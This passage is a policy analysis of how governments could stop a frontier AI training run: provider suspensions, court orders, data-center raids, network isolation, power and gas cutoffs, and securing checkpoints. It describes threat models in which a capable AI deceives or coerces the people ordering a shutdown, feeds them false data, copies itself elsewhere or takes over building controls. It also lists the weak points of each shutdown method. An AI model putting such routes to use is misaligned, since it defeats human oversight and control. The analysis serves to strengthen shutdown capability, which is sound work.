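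None of these customers used large numbers of accelerators, which are much harder to replace than email or web servers. The cases are therefore good evidence of how fast a provider can act, but weaker evidence of how fast a developer could move a training run elsewhere.

### Why a provider might hesitate

A provider asked to suspend a developer would first look at the contract. Amazon's standard terms have allowed it to end service immediately to comply with the law or with requests from governmental entities. But the largest developers negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret. If the government made only an informal request, the provider would risk a lawsuit. In the test case, it would also lose about $2.4 million a day in rent.

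A formal order would give the provider a much better defense against claims for damages, and a law could remove that risk entirely. The Defense Production Act already protects companies from damages for complying with orders issued under it, but it is meant to increase production, so it is a doubtful basis for ordering a training run to stop.

Many providers also have a stake in the developer. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, and OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of Microsoft's outstanding commercial contracts by the end of that year. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024. Such a provider would lose rent, and its shares in the developer would lose value, so it might give the developer more warning than officials wanted or contest the order.

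Google has mixed motives because it invests in Anthropic, supplies it and competes with it. Anthropic could claim that Google had used a vague government request to hurt a rival. A written order that left Google no discretion would protect both companies from that suspicion.

Stopping a training run would disrupt the provider's other customers less than stopping inference, because a cluster of 50,000 accelerators normally serves one customer at a time. But if the provider suspended the developer's whole account, hospitals, banks and government agencies that used the developer's public models could lose service without warning. Officials would do better to ask the provider to suspend only the training cluster.

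### Runs with more than one host

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work across others. Developers already have the contracts to do this. Latham & Watkins advises companies that rely on cloud computing to plan for losing access to it. That advice concerns export controls, but the same plan would work against a stop order.

To replace the cloud campus in the test case, the developer would need about 58 MW of IT power elsewhere, 7 percent of what Stargate Abilene can draw. A company with several large suppliers could free that much by postponing experiments. Moving the checkpoint would take minutes or hours, as long as the developer could still access it.

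The type of chip might matter more. A run on Nvidia GPUs could move to another provider's Nvidia GPUs fairly easily, but moving it to Google's TPUs or Amazon's own chips could require weeks of software work, unless the developer had already trained on those chips too.

Officials could keep a developer from moving the run to another provider by telling every large provider at the same hour not to host it. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing, so there would be few to notify, and American providers could apply the instruction in their foreign data centers too. Each provider would still need a way to recognize the run if it arrived under another name. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a platform where providers would share information about customers' computing use. However, the paper proposes reports to the government only twice a year, so a developer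 could finish a 60-day run between them.

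## Entering data centers, seizing servers and cutting the network

If neither the developer nor the cloud provider stops the run in the test case, officials can send people to the two campuses. At the leased campus, where the landlord has no account to suspend, this may be the only way to stop the machines apart from cutting their power. American agents have entered data centers many times, usually to collect evidence about one customer. No public case involved halting a computation close to the size of a frontier training run.

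### What a court can authorize

Officers normally need a judge's approval to enter a private data center unless someone entitled to admit them does so. A landlord can open the shared areas but generally cannot consent to a search of rooms that a tenant has leased. The main forms of approval differ in speed and in what they allow:

| Approval | What officials must show | Typical time to obtain | What it allows |
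|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Probable cause that the site holds evidence of a crime | Hours, if the affidavit is ready | Entering, then copying or removing listed items |
| Inspection warrant | A statute that provides for inspections, and a reasonable basis for this one | Hours to days | Looking at equipment and records |
| Temporary restraining order | A probable violation of law and immediate, irreparable harm | Hours to days | Commanding a company to stop or disconnect something, for up to 14 days and usually one extension |
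| Forfeiture seizure warrant | Probable cause that the property is tied to certain crimes | Hours to days for equipment; a building normally requires a hearing first | Taking possession |

A search warrant is quick but poorly suited to stopping a training run. It covers evidence of a crime, and training a model is not a crime. Judges can generally approve searches only in their own district, so campuses in two states would need two warrants. A warrant also does not require the company to stop anything. In the case against the file-sharing company Megaupload, the U.S. government's *Response of the United States to Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) argued that a warrant obliges a company only to provide physical access, and that agents must find and collect the data themselves. Agents could switch off servers to seize them, but the owner could restart any they left behind.

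A restraining order is closer to a stop order, because it commands a company to act. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side if advance notice would cause harm. Companies usually carry out such orders themselves, since defiance is contempt of court, but the judge can direct the US Marshals Service to enforce them. In 2011, a federal court in Connecticut directed the Marshals to enforce an order, and had the FBI assist, in a case against the operators of Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers.

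The best precedent for a data center is from June 2009, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Pricewert, a hosting company that traded as 3FN. Its servers hosted spyware and child pornography and controlled hijacked computers. The *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California required the data centers housing 3FN's machines to disconnect them, secure the area around them and suspend the company's entry credentials, all without warning 3FN. Agents could enter to serve the order and check that the data centers had complied. A similar order to the landlord in the test case would also have to require someone to turn the accelerators off.

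The government can ask for such an order only if the developer is probably breaking a law. A new statute could create that law, or it could let an agency act without going to court first. Existing safety laws include examples of both approaches. Perez explains that a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close a plant, and that the Secretary of Labor must ask a federal court to do so. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when a lawsuit is impracticable.

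### What past raids took

At 6 a.m. on 2 April 2009, FBI agents with a search warrant entered the Dallas data center of Core IP Networks and apparently took every server in it, according to *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center* (Miller, 2009). The machines served about 50 businesses, including phone companies, and the raid reportedly disrupted the service that locates 911 callers in parts of the country. The FBI said that restoring the servers could take several days. Liquid Motors, which managed inventories for car dealers, asked a federal court to make the FBI return its servers, but the court refused within days, according to *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI* (Zetter, 2009).

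Three weeks earlier, agents had raided another Dallas host, Crydon Technology. The owner said they took about 220 servers, along with routers, cabinets and power strips (Zetter 2009, *FBI Defends Disruptive Raids on Texas Data Centers*). He told the trade publication Data Center Knowledge that more than 300 customers had equipment there.

The FBI was investigating an alleged fraud against AT&T and Verizon. *Nineteen indicted in massive cybercrime conspiracy* (2010) describes the criminal charges that followed. The owners of both raided companies had a motive to call the raids indiscriminate, and the FBI's affidavit named Core IP's chief executive. But the owners' word is not the only evidence that the raids harmed other customers, because the FBI itself invited affected companies to come forward so that it could speed up its analysis.

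Early on 21 June 2011, the FBI took servers that DigitalOne, a Swiss hosting company, kept in a data center in Reston, Virginia. The agents were interested in one client. DigitalOne's chief executive said that at least 120 companies lost their websites and were still offline 35 hours later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011). DigitalOne had no employees on site (The Daily Beast, *FBI Seizes Web Servers*, 2011) to tell the agents which server belonged to which client.

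It is not clear how much the FBI took. DigitalOne said the agents were supposed to remove only three servers, according to Schwartz (2011), in *Are You Ready For An FBI Server Takedown?*. The company first reported losing three enclosures, according to iTnews' *FBI rack raid knocks 'tens' offline*, but later mentioned a single enclosure of 16 servers, according to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011). One of the servers belonged to Instapaper, a service for saving articles, but its hard drives were in a separate enclosure that the agents left in place. The same could happen at a training site, where checkpoints are usually on different machines from the accelerators. If agents removed only the accelerators, the developer could resume training elsewhere.

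In Dallas and Reston, uninvolved customers suffered because they shared a room or a rack with the target. The leased campus in the test case has only one tenant, so agents would be very unlikely to take another company's machines by mistake.

### Who keeps the machines

In the Megaupload case, agents copied the data they wanted and left the hardware. Megaupload had rented 1,103 servers, holding about 25 petabytes of data, from Carpathia Hosting. Nearly 570 of them were in Ashburn, Virginia, where agents carried out a search warrant on 19 January 2012. Eight days later, prosecutors announced that they had finished the search and no longer controlled the servers.

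This left Carpathia with machines it could not reuse or safely erase. Carpathia Hosting's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) put the cost of keeping them powered and connected at more than $9,000 a day. Megaupload wanted the data for its defense, the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted users to get their files back, and the film studios wanted evidence for possible lawsuits. The government refused to take the servers but objected to Megaupload having them, because it feared the company might move them abroad or restart its business.

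The government also denied that it owed Carpathia anything. It suspected that Carpathia's continuing storage cost was only an accounting entry, since Carpathia was moving the servers into its own vacant space. In April 2012 the judge told the parties to negotiate. More than three years later they still had no agreement, according to the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Renewed Motion for Protective Order* (2015) filed by QTS, which had bought Carpathia. QTS was still storing the unused servers, at a cost of about $5,760 a month.

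A stop order that lasted months would raise the same dispute at a much greater cost. An idle campus in the test case costs about $2.4 million a day, and its owner would quickly ask a court to let it use the machines for something else. The order could avoid some of the dispute by specifying who keeps the hardware and who pays. The evidence would be easier to store, since Megaupload's data took up as much space as about 2,000 checkpoints of 12 TB each.

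### Seven hundred racks

In September 2019, German police seized about 200 servers from CyberBunker, which hosted drug markets and other criminal sites in a former NATO bunker in Traben-Trarbach. More than 600 officers took part, including the elite GSG 9 unit, according to the German broadcaster DW. The bunker had iron doors and went five floors underground. None of the suspects was inside during the raid, and some reports put the number of servers there as high as 2,000, according to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics. Investigators expected to need months or years to go through the data.

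A campus in the test case is much larger. Recent systems hold 72 accelerators per rack, so its 50,000 accelerators would fill about 700 racks. Each rack in Nvidia's version holds 18 servers, weighs about 1.4 tonnes and has pipes that carry coolant to the chips. The campus would have about 12,500 accelerator servers, more than 11 times as many as Megaupload rented in the United States and Canada together.

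Removing the racks would mean draining the coolant, disconnecting the power and network cables, and rolling out close to 1,000 tonnes of equipment. If a crew needed two hours per rack, which is only a guess, ten crews working around the clock would need almost six days. The equipment would fill about 50 trucks carrying 20 tonnes each. Officials would then need a secure warehouse for equipment worth roughly $2 billion, at about $3 million a rack.

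Officers could instead seize a few parts that the whole run depends on, such as the switches that connect the racks or the servers that schedule jobs. A synchronized run would stop immediately. But the developer could probably rebuild a scheduler within hours and might have spare switches, so officers would have to stay on site to prevent repairs.

### Taking control of a running site

Since officers cannot carry a campus away, they have to control it where it stands. The guards and technicians in the building look after doors, electricity and cooling, whereas the engineers who operate the training run usually work elsewhere. Officers who reach the server halls may therefore find nobody who can pause the job. Three kinds of control system matter, and different companies operate them at the two campuses in the test case:

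| Control system | Effect on the run | Cloud campus | Leased campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Saves a checkpoint and pauses the run | Developer | Developer |
| Server management network | Switches off any or all servers | Cloud provider | Developer |
| Building controls for cooling | Without coolant, chips slow down and then shut off, with some risk of damage | Cloud provider | Landlord |

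To use either of the two gentler methods at the leased campus, officers would need help from one of the developer's engineers or from an outside specialist who could get into the management network.

If officers occupied the building but left the developer's remote connections open, engineers elsewhere could restart jobs, delete files or change passwords. Cutting the connections first would prevent this, but it would also lock out any engineer willing to save the run properly. If an engineer cooperates, officers should pause the run, check the latest checkpoint and then cut remote access. Otherwise, they should cut remote access immediately and then switch off the servers, which loses only minutes of work.

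Courts can order people to help. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. But in 2016 Apple fought an order to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and after about six weeks the government withdrew its demand because it had found another way in. A landlord ordered to open doors and explain the cooling system would be in much the same position as the telephone company, while engineers ordered to break their own company's access controls would have an argument closer to Apple's.

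Officials should also avoid sending everyone home. Perez notes that when a court closes a dangerous workplace under the federal safety statute, the order cannot bar the people needed to shut it down safely. A data center is less hazardous than a chemical plant, but it still has high-voltage equipment, pressurized coolant and, at the leased campus, gas turbines. Keeping staff on site assumes that they will cooperate, and some companies have obstructed inspectors at the door.

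A government can take over a company quickly, at least on paper, if the company's managers stay. In April 1952 President Truman ordered the government to take possession of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. It appointed the companies' own presidents as operating managers, and the mills kept running as before. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had lacked the authority. A president who seized a data center without a statute authorizing it would face the same legal challenge and a harder task, because the managers would have to be willing to stop production.

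### Cutting the outside links

Network isolation disconnects a campus from all outside networks. The developer's engineers lose remote control, the two campuses can no longer exchange data, and nobody can copy weights out over the network. Isolation also keeps any AI agents running inside from reaching outside systems.

The run may continue after the outside network is cut, because its accelerators communicate over cables inside the campus and the training data is probably already in local storage. In the test case, cutting the link between the campuses could leave two slower runs, each training its own version of the model. If a restart required a remote engineer, the accelerators would sit idle until someone on site intervened.

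Once the network is cut, no one can pause the run remotely, and the developer cannot monitor it from outside. Officials who want to stop the run should therefore halt it before cutting the network, or have someone in the building who can halt it afterward.

An accident at Facebook in October 2021 shows what losing these links can do. A faulty maintenance command disconnected the company's data centers from one another and from the internet for about six hours. The backup network that engineers used for remote repairs also failed, so the company had to send people to the sites. Strict physical security slowed their entry, and the repairs were slow because the company had designed the equipment to be hard to modify. Electricity use at individual data centers fell by tens of megawatts because the servers had less to do, but the machines stayed on. A training run would probably have slowed less,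 because it doesn't need requests from outside.

Several companies can cut a data center's network links. The site operator can unplug the fibers where they enter the buildings, which takes minutes with an accurate plan. Carriers can disable their own circuits remotely. Internet exchanges, where networks hand traffic to one another, control only the traffic that passes through them, so blocking a campus at an exchange would not affect a private line between two sites, such as a cloud provider's own fiber.

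The missed path that Colgan and colleagues warn about is likely at a large site, because operators deliberately use several carriers and separate routes so that one severed cable cannot take the site offline. Many also have a cellular or satellite connection for emergency repairs. How much a missed path matters depends on its speed:

- An ordinary 10-gigabit line could carry a terabyte of weights out in about 13 minutes, and a 12 TB checkpoint in under three hours.
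- A satellite terminal that uploads 20 megabits a second would need more than four days for the weights alone.
- Either could carry the commands that restart a job, which amount to a few lines of text.

Copying data out over a slow link gives officials time to find the link, but any working link restores remote control immediately. The surest check is for someone in the building to trace every cable that leaves it and look for antennas, starting from the operator's plans and confirming them on foot.

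### Who can order a disconnection

The 3FN order dealt with missed paths by covering both the data centers and the "upstream" companies that connected 3FN to the internet. Any of them that kept serving 3FN after learning of the order would itself have been bound by its prohibitions.

The order also cut off 3FN's legitimate customers. Within two weeks, more than 20 of them had asked the court for access to their data, according to the U.S. District Court's *Order Appointing Temporary Receiver* (2009). One said it was losing thousands of dollars a day. The court appointed a receiver, with an initial $25,000 from the FTC, to copy data for customers who could show that it was lawfully theirs and that they had no backup. A campus used only for training has few such customers, but officials would need a similar arrangement for one that also handled public requests.

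The judge acted without hearing 3FN because the FTC had evidence that the company was run from abroad through shell companies, had ignored complaints and would probably move its operations if warned. Nobody appeared for 3FN at the hearing on 15 June. A frontier developer has known offices and lawyers who could be in court within hours, so a judge would be less willing to rule without hearing from it.

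Since 2006, the Department of Homeland Security has had a procedure for asking wireless carriers to shut down cellular service in an emergency, for example to prevent someone from detonating a bomb by phone. A federal coordination center checks that the request is genuine and then contacts the carriers. The procedure could help cut off a data center's cellular backup, but it was not written for fiber lines.

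The broadest power is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close communications facilities or take them over, with compensation for their owners. The president can do this to radio facilities after proclaiming a national emergency, but to wire facilities, which would include fiber, only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war involving the United States. A president could therefore close a campus's satellite link more easily than its main connections.

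Presidents have used the section mainly for radio, and none has used it to disconnect a data center. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt used it to let a wartime board control or close radio stations. In 1951 President Truman used it for a plan to take most broadcasters off the air during an air raid, so that enemy bombers could not navigate by their signals. In 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins argued that it already gave the president sweeping power over the internet in wartime and that their cybersecurity bill would be narrower.

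It is also unclear whether a data center is a "facility or station for wire communication" under the section, or only a customer of one. If it is only a customer, the president would have to act against each carrier's lines instead, and a developer's private fiber might raise the same question. If officials with a 24-hour deadline had a law to base it on, they would do better to seek a restraining order against both the site operator and the carriers, as the FTC did with 3FN.

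## Cutting electric power to a data center

Cutting a data center's electricity requires no password and no help from the developer's engineers, so people often suggest it as a last resort against a dangerous AI system. But the utility's switches don't cut off the batteries and generators that a data center keeps for blackouts, so a campus can keep training for a day or more after losing its grid connection.

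### From the power line to the rack

A large campus usually takes electricity from the transmission grid at 115,000 volts or more. Transformers in a substation beside the site lower the voltage, and switchgear, a set of large breakers in metal cabinets, divides the supply among the buildings. Smaller transformers near the server halls lower the voltage again to a few hundred volts. The current then passes through a bank of batteries that covers short interruptions and on to the racks, where power supplies convert it for the chips. Backup generators connect upstream of the batteries through switches that select whichever source is working.

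| Where to cut | Who can do it | What happens if nobody does anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | The utility that owns the line, from its control room, sometimes on the grid operator's instruction | Batteries and generators take over; other customers on the line may lose power |
| Campus substation | The utility or, at some large sites, the campus owner | Batteries and generators take over |
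| Site switchgear | Site operator | One building switches to its backup |
| Generators | Site operator | Nothing, as long as the grid is connected |
| Battery output | Site operator | The hall goes dark at once |
| Rack or server | Whoever operates the servers | That rack stops |

Only the last two cuts halt the computation by themselves, and utilities control neither. Some halls also have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires, that disconnects all the computing equipment in the room. The US electrical code requires one in rooms built under its special rules for computer equipment, but many operators choose not to build under those rules because someone might press the button by accident.

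### After the grid connection is lost

When power is cut to a hall with full backup, batteries take the load within a fraction of a second. Diesel generators start in about ten seconds and take over within a minute or so, well before the batteries run out, typically after about five minutes. The pumps that circulate coolant run on the same generators. After that, how long the hall can keep running depends on fuel. A widely used industry standard calls for at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for one or two days.

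Some AI campuses lack full backup power. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the grid supply at its new Atlanta site was reliable enough to do without generators and batteries for its GPUs. Opening the utility's breaker at a site like that would stop the GPUs immediately. If the operator still had backup for storage and networking, the run would halt while the checkpoints stayed intact and accessible, which is close to ideal for a stop order. Officials should therefore first ask which equipment the generators supply, and then how many generators there are.

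Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost grid power. Northern Virginia alone has had at least three large events of this kind. *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, by alchristie, reproduces a Wall Street Journal report on two of them, and ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026) compares the first with the latest.

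| Date | What failed | Load that left the grid | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | A high-voltage line | About 1,500 MW, at 60 to 70 data centers | The sites ran on backup for hours because they did not switch back automatically |
| February 2025 | A high-voltage line | Less than 2,000 MW, at about 40 data centers | The grid operator quickly reduced supply to match |
| 22 July 2026 | Equipment on a high-voltage line | 3,000 to 3,800 MW | The sites returned after a short time |

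In July 2026 the utility, Dominion Energy, said it had not disconnected anyone and that the data centers' own control systems had switched them to backup power, according to The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, gives a higher figure, 3.8 GW, and reports that the event was the largest of its kind in the history of PJM, which operates the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. PJM is now considering standards that would require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances.

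These events are good evidence that backup systems start reliably and automatically, even dozens at a time. They are weaker evidence about a deliberate cut, because it might last for days and the operator might have trouble getting fuel afterward. Most of the sites also serve cloud customers and websites, whose owners pay for continuous service. A training campus needs continuous service less because its run can resume from a checkpoint.

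### How long the fuel lasts

Suppose that the cloud campus in the test case has enough diesel generators for its whole load. That would take about 24 machines of 3 MW each, plus spares. A large diesel generator burns about 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, so the campus would need:

70,000 kW × 0.07 gallons per kWh = 4,900 gallons an hour

That is about 118,000 gallons a day, or 15 tanker trucks carrying 8,000 gallons each. With two days of fuel in its tanks, the campus could run past the 24-hour deadline without a delivery. If the developer shut down half the accelerators and restarted the run on the rest, the fuel would last nearly four days.

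A determined developer could afford to keep running on diesel. At an assumed $5 a gallon, the fuel would cost about $590,000 a day, a quarter of the $2.4 million a day it costs to rent 50,000 accelerators. Federal air rules do not limit how long emergency generators may run in a real emergency, although local permits often cap their hours or fuel. To keep the campus without power, officials would have to stop the fuel deliveries, which are easy to see from the road, or have someone switch off the generators, each of which has its own emergency stop.

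The leased campus makes its own electricity, so disconnecting it from the grid would achieve nothing even if it had a connection. The equivalent step there is to shut off the gas. Turbines of a suitable size burn about 9.6 cubic feet of gas per kilowatt-hour:

70,000 kW × 9.6 cubic feet per kWh ≈ 670,000 cubic feet an hour

This comes to about 16 million cubic feet of gas a day. Diesel is stored in tanks, but the pipeline delivers gas continuously, so a site like this normally stores little or none. If the pipeline company closed the valve at its metering station, the gas left in the site's own pipes would probably last minutes. The batteries would then run down and the machines would stop. Trucks of liquefied gas could replace the pipeline only if the site had the equipment to receive them, and it would need about 20 truckloads a day.

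Some gas turbines can also burn diesel, and a large site may have two gas connections. Without either, a campus powered by its own gas turbines would lose power within an hour of a gas cutoff, while a campus on the public grid, which looks less independent, could run for days after losing grid power.

### On-site generation at frontier sites

Several of the largest AI sites now generate some or all of their own power. xAI built a power plant with as many as 35 gas turbines to get its Colossus site running quickly, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The developer of Stargate Abilene has a permit for about 360 MW of gas turbines, less than half of what the site's computers can draw.

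Anthropic agreed in September 2026 to pay $3.4 billion for gas-fired generators with up to 1.7 GW of output, according to The Legal 500's *The Juice Is Worth The (Mechanical) Squeeze* (2026). Delivery will take up to two years, and Anthropic reportedly still prefers to rent generation. At a site with rented generators, the rental company may employ the people who know how to shut them down safely, so a shutdown order would have to reach that company too.

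These are prominent cases rather than a count, but the trend toward on-site power is clear. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that up to 58 percent of data centers' power would have to come from alternative sources if they kept growing at the current rate without drawing more power from the grid. Much of the on-site capacity is what RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* calls bridge power, which supplies a site until it gets full grid service. A campus that today can be stopped only through its gas supply may therefore have both gas and grid power in two years, which would make it harder to cut off.

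On-site plants also break down. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that some data center developers who lacked the expertise to maintain their turbines have damaged them and asked established power companies for help. It adds that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing includes fuel prices and pipeline limits among its risks. If a site defied the government, telling repair companies and parts suppliers not to help it would gradually reduce its power over weeks or months, but would have little effect on the first day.

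### The Brown University argument

Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power in cases between a mild incident and a civilizational emergency, when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that officials can identify and no developer can shut it down. In a mild case, the developer or the data center would act. In a civilizational emergency, officials might quickly disregard legal and organizational obstacles.

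Four things could bring officials to that point:

- The developer is unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons.
- The developer is unable to act because the system is operating autonomously.
- The system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it.
- The people in charge cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable AI system could cause all four failures by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown, or by feeding them false data. The failures would then tend to happen together, because an adversarial system would try to cause them all.

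The paper identifies five ways a power cut ordered in that situation could fail, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, on-site power that keeps a disconnected site running, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power quickly within the law. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility, or for a computing site whose activity could harm people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order a disconnection, but the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by then.

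Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. Perez treats the power supply as one of six places where someone could stop an AI system, and found no instrument in force that covers it.

Colgan and colleagues exclude agents that can move before an order reaches them, because they think a power cut is unlikely to stop those agents. A training run is too large to move that quickly, and the 24-hour deadline in the test case gives a judge more time than an escaped agent would. But the legal gap and the on-site power are still obstacles.

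### What the existing powers are for

The obvious federal tool is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, a 1935 provision for wars and electricity emergencies. It lets the Secretary of Energy order temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, all of which are meant to get power to people who need it. A lawyer could argue that control over delivery includes directing power away from a data center, but the emergency would normally have to be a shortage of electricity rather than a dangerous training run.

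The department's order to PJM in October 2026 best illustrates the difference. Warm weather and the many power plants down for maintenance had raised the risk of blackouts. The National reported that the order led PJM to "direct data centres and other large-load customers to switch to back-up generation" if necessary. It stayed in force until 16 October. PJM's own alert for that week required no action from customers.

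On paper, this order let the government take data centers off the public grid, but it relied on their generators to keep the computers running while homes used the grid power. The department counted 35 GW of unused backup generation nationwide, enough for 500 campuses like those in the test case, and treated it as a resource to draw on. Section 202(c) also protects companies from environmental penalties for what they must do to comply. A stop order modeled on the October order would therefore have required the campus to start its generators and removed one of the legal limits on running them.

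The order had precedents. In July the department told data centers on the East Coast to use backup generators during a heat wave (Hale, 2026). Spotlight PA (2026) counted six such authorizations since May, including extensions, for PJM and Southwest Power Pool, another grid operator. Neither operator had needed to use the authority at the time of its report. The episode shows that the government can issue these orders quickly enough to respond to a weather forecast, through grid operators that already know how to reach the sites. It provides no evidence of how a data center would respond to an order it wanted to resist.

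Section 215A of the same act, added in 2015, comes closer. It allows the president to declare a grid security emergency, for example when someone is about to use electronic communications to attack the grid's control systems. The Secretary can then, without notice or a hearing, order companies that own, operate or use critical electric infrastructure to take whatever measures are necessary to protect the grid. If an AI agent were attacking utilities from a known campus, the government could plausibly use this section to cut off the campus's power. The section would not cover a training run that officials merely considered too dangerous to continue.

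Grid operators can also order utilities to disconnect customers as a last resort when demand threatens to exceed supply, a step called load shedding. A grid operator that ordered one campus disconnected despite having enough power would break its own rules, and the utility would risk a lawsuit for complying. Outside emergencies, a utility normally has to serve every customer on terms that a state commission has approved. Those terms usually allow disconnection for unpaid bills, tampering or a dangerous electrical fault, often after notice.

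In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to explain or change their rules for very large customers. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that FERC left retail service to the states, and that the operators' proposals cover, among other things, when they may curtail power to these customers.

Texas has gone furthest at the state level. Its Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, was written to protect the grid as data centers multiplied. It requires large new sites to install equipment that lets the utility cut them off when it is already shedding load. In an energy emergency, the grid operator can also tell them to use their backup generators or reduce demand. According to The Spokesman-Review, a rulemaking would settle when and how utilities could cut the power.

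A Texas data center built under this law should have a working remote switch, so an official would have far less to improvise. But the switch cuts off only grid power, and the law provides for its use only when electricity is short. The law's general threshold is 75 MW, so neither 70 MW campus in the test case would have to install the equipment unless regulators set a lower threshold.

Contracts can also let a utility reduce a data center's power. OpenAI plans a campus in Georgia that will need about 3,200 MW, and Georgia Power will be able to reduce delivery by up to 1,000 MW at times of high demand, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026). The site would still have more than two-thirds of its supply, and it could replace some of the lost power with batteries or its own generation.

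The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that local governments reserve the right to shut off a data center's power temporarily if residents would otherwise lose service. Such a clause would help enforce a stop order if it also allowed shutoffs for dangerous computation and required the site to switch off its generators. Officials would have to negotiate it before approving the connection, while the developer still wants their approval.

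Utilities can act quickly when the law allows it. In October 2019 the California utility PG&E cut power to more than 700,000 customer accounts to prevent its lines from starting wildfires. It needed no court order, because state regulators had already confirmed that utilities could shut off lines for safety. That danger came from the electricity itself, but the example suggests that legislators could close the legal gap with a comparable rule for data centers under a valid stop order.

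Governors may be an exception to the Brown paper's conclusion about state officials. California law, for instance, lets the governor commandeer private property in a declared emergency. No one has tested such a law against a data center, and a utility asked to disconnect a large customer under one might well want a judge to confirm the governor's authority first.

### Harm to neighbors, tenants and equipment

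Suddenly cutting power to either campus in the test case would cause a local problem at worst, but cutting off a much larger load could disturb a whole region. One morning in July 2026, data centers drawing about 3 percent of PJM's total demand disconnected, which made lights flicker for about ten minutes from Chicago to Boston and Miami. OpenAI's planned Georgia campus would draw about as much power as all of those data centers combined. To stop a run there, a utility would have to lower the campus's load in steps, with the site's cooperation, or risk damaging the grid.

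Reconnecting a data center requires as much care as disconnecting it, because a large load that returns quickly can depress the grid's frequency and local voltage (*From Grid to Chip*, 2026). If the data center will be restarted, the order should require the utility and the operator to agree on a schedule for reconnecting it.

The harm to people nearby depends mainly on the wiring. A large campus usually has its own substation, so the utility can disconnect it without affecting homes. A smaller data center may share a line with other customers. If it switched to diesel generators after the cut, its neighbors would get noise and exhaust for as long as the fuel lasted.

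The effect on other tenants is a greater concern. Cutting power to a building with many customers disrupts all of them, including any hospital or emergency service that uses servers there, much as the Dallas raids of 2009 did. Neither campus in the test case has this problem if it hosts only the training run. Officials would need to confirm that with the cloud provider, because a large site may also serve the public.

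A pre-training run loses only minutes of work when its power is cut, but a power cut is riskier for the equipment than an orderly pause. Perez also warns that cutting power may corrupt logs, which investigators would want, and that it does not undo what an AI system has already done elsewhere. For example, a payment that an agent has sent will still go through.

### Why keep a weak backstop

The argument for keeping a power cut as an option is that it fails for different reasons than a software stop. A software stop can fail because monitoring missed something, an agent holds a credential nobody knows about, or an automatic halt has a bug, as happened at OpenAI in September. None of these problems prevents a technician from opening a breaker by hand.

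If a software stop and a power cut failed independently, even an unreliable power cut would help a lot. For example, if the software stop failed one time in ten and the power cut failed half the time, both would fail only one time in twenty, half the risk of relying on the software stop alone.

The weak point of a power cutoff as a backstop is that it may not be independent of the developer or the AI. A developer that refuses to stop the run can also refuel its generators. A capable AI agent might get into the site's building controls or the utility's network, since modern breakers receive commands electronically. The cutoff is therefore most independent when people operate the equipment by hand, and least independent when officials rely on the company they are trying to stop.

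At the cloud campus in the test case, the order of the steps would matter more than their speed. If the utility opened its breaker first, the campus would switch to diesel generators and could run for days. If officers or the provider's technicians disabled the generators before telling the utility to disconnect, the batteries would keep the machines running for about five minutes, long enough to save a last checkpoint if the developer cooperated. At the leased campus, officers would check for diesel backup, then shut down the turbines or have the gas company close its valve.

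Either way, someone with authority has to be inside the site or have the operator's help, so a power cut would add to the physical entry described earlier but not replace it. Cutting power to both campuses would also leave the developer's internal agents running if their few hundred servers were elsewhere.

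## Securing checkpoints and weights, and checking that the stop holds

Whatever method officials use to halt the run in the test case, its checkpoints remain on the developer's drives. If the planned 60-day run stops on day 48, finishing it would take another 12 days on 100,000 accelerators, or 1.2 million accelerator-days. The developer could do the same work from the last checkpoint in four months on 10,000 accelerators, at a site that draws 14 MW and attracts little attention.

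The developer might not need to finish the run. A model's quality rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing used to train it, so stopping a run four-fifths of the way through loses only about a tenth of the improvement that ten times as much computing would bring. A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training usually needs a short finishing stage, in which the updates to its weights shrink, and the developer could then go straight to RL training.

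### Where the copies are

A developer keeps copies of its models in several places, and different people can lock each one.

| Place | What it normally holds | Who can lock it |
|---|---|---|
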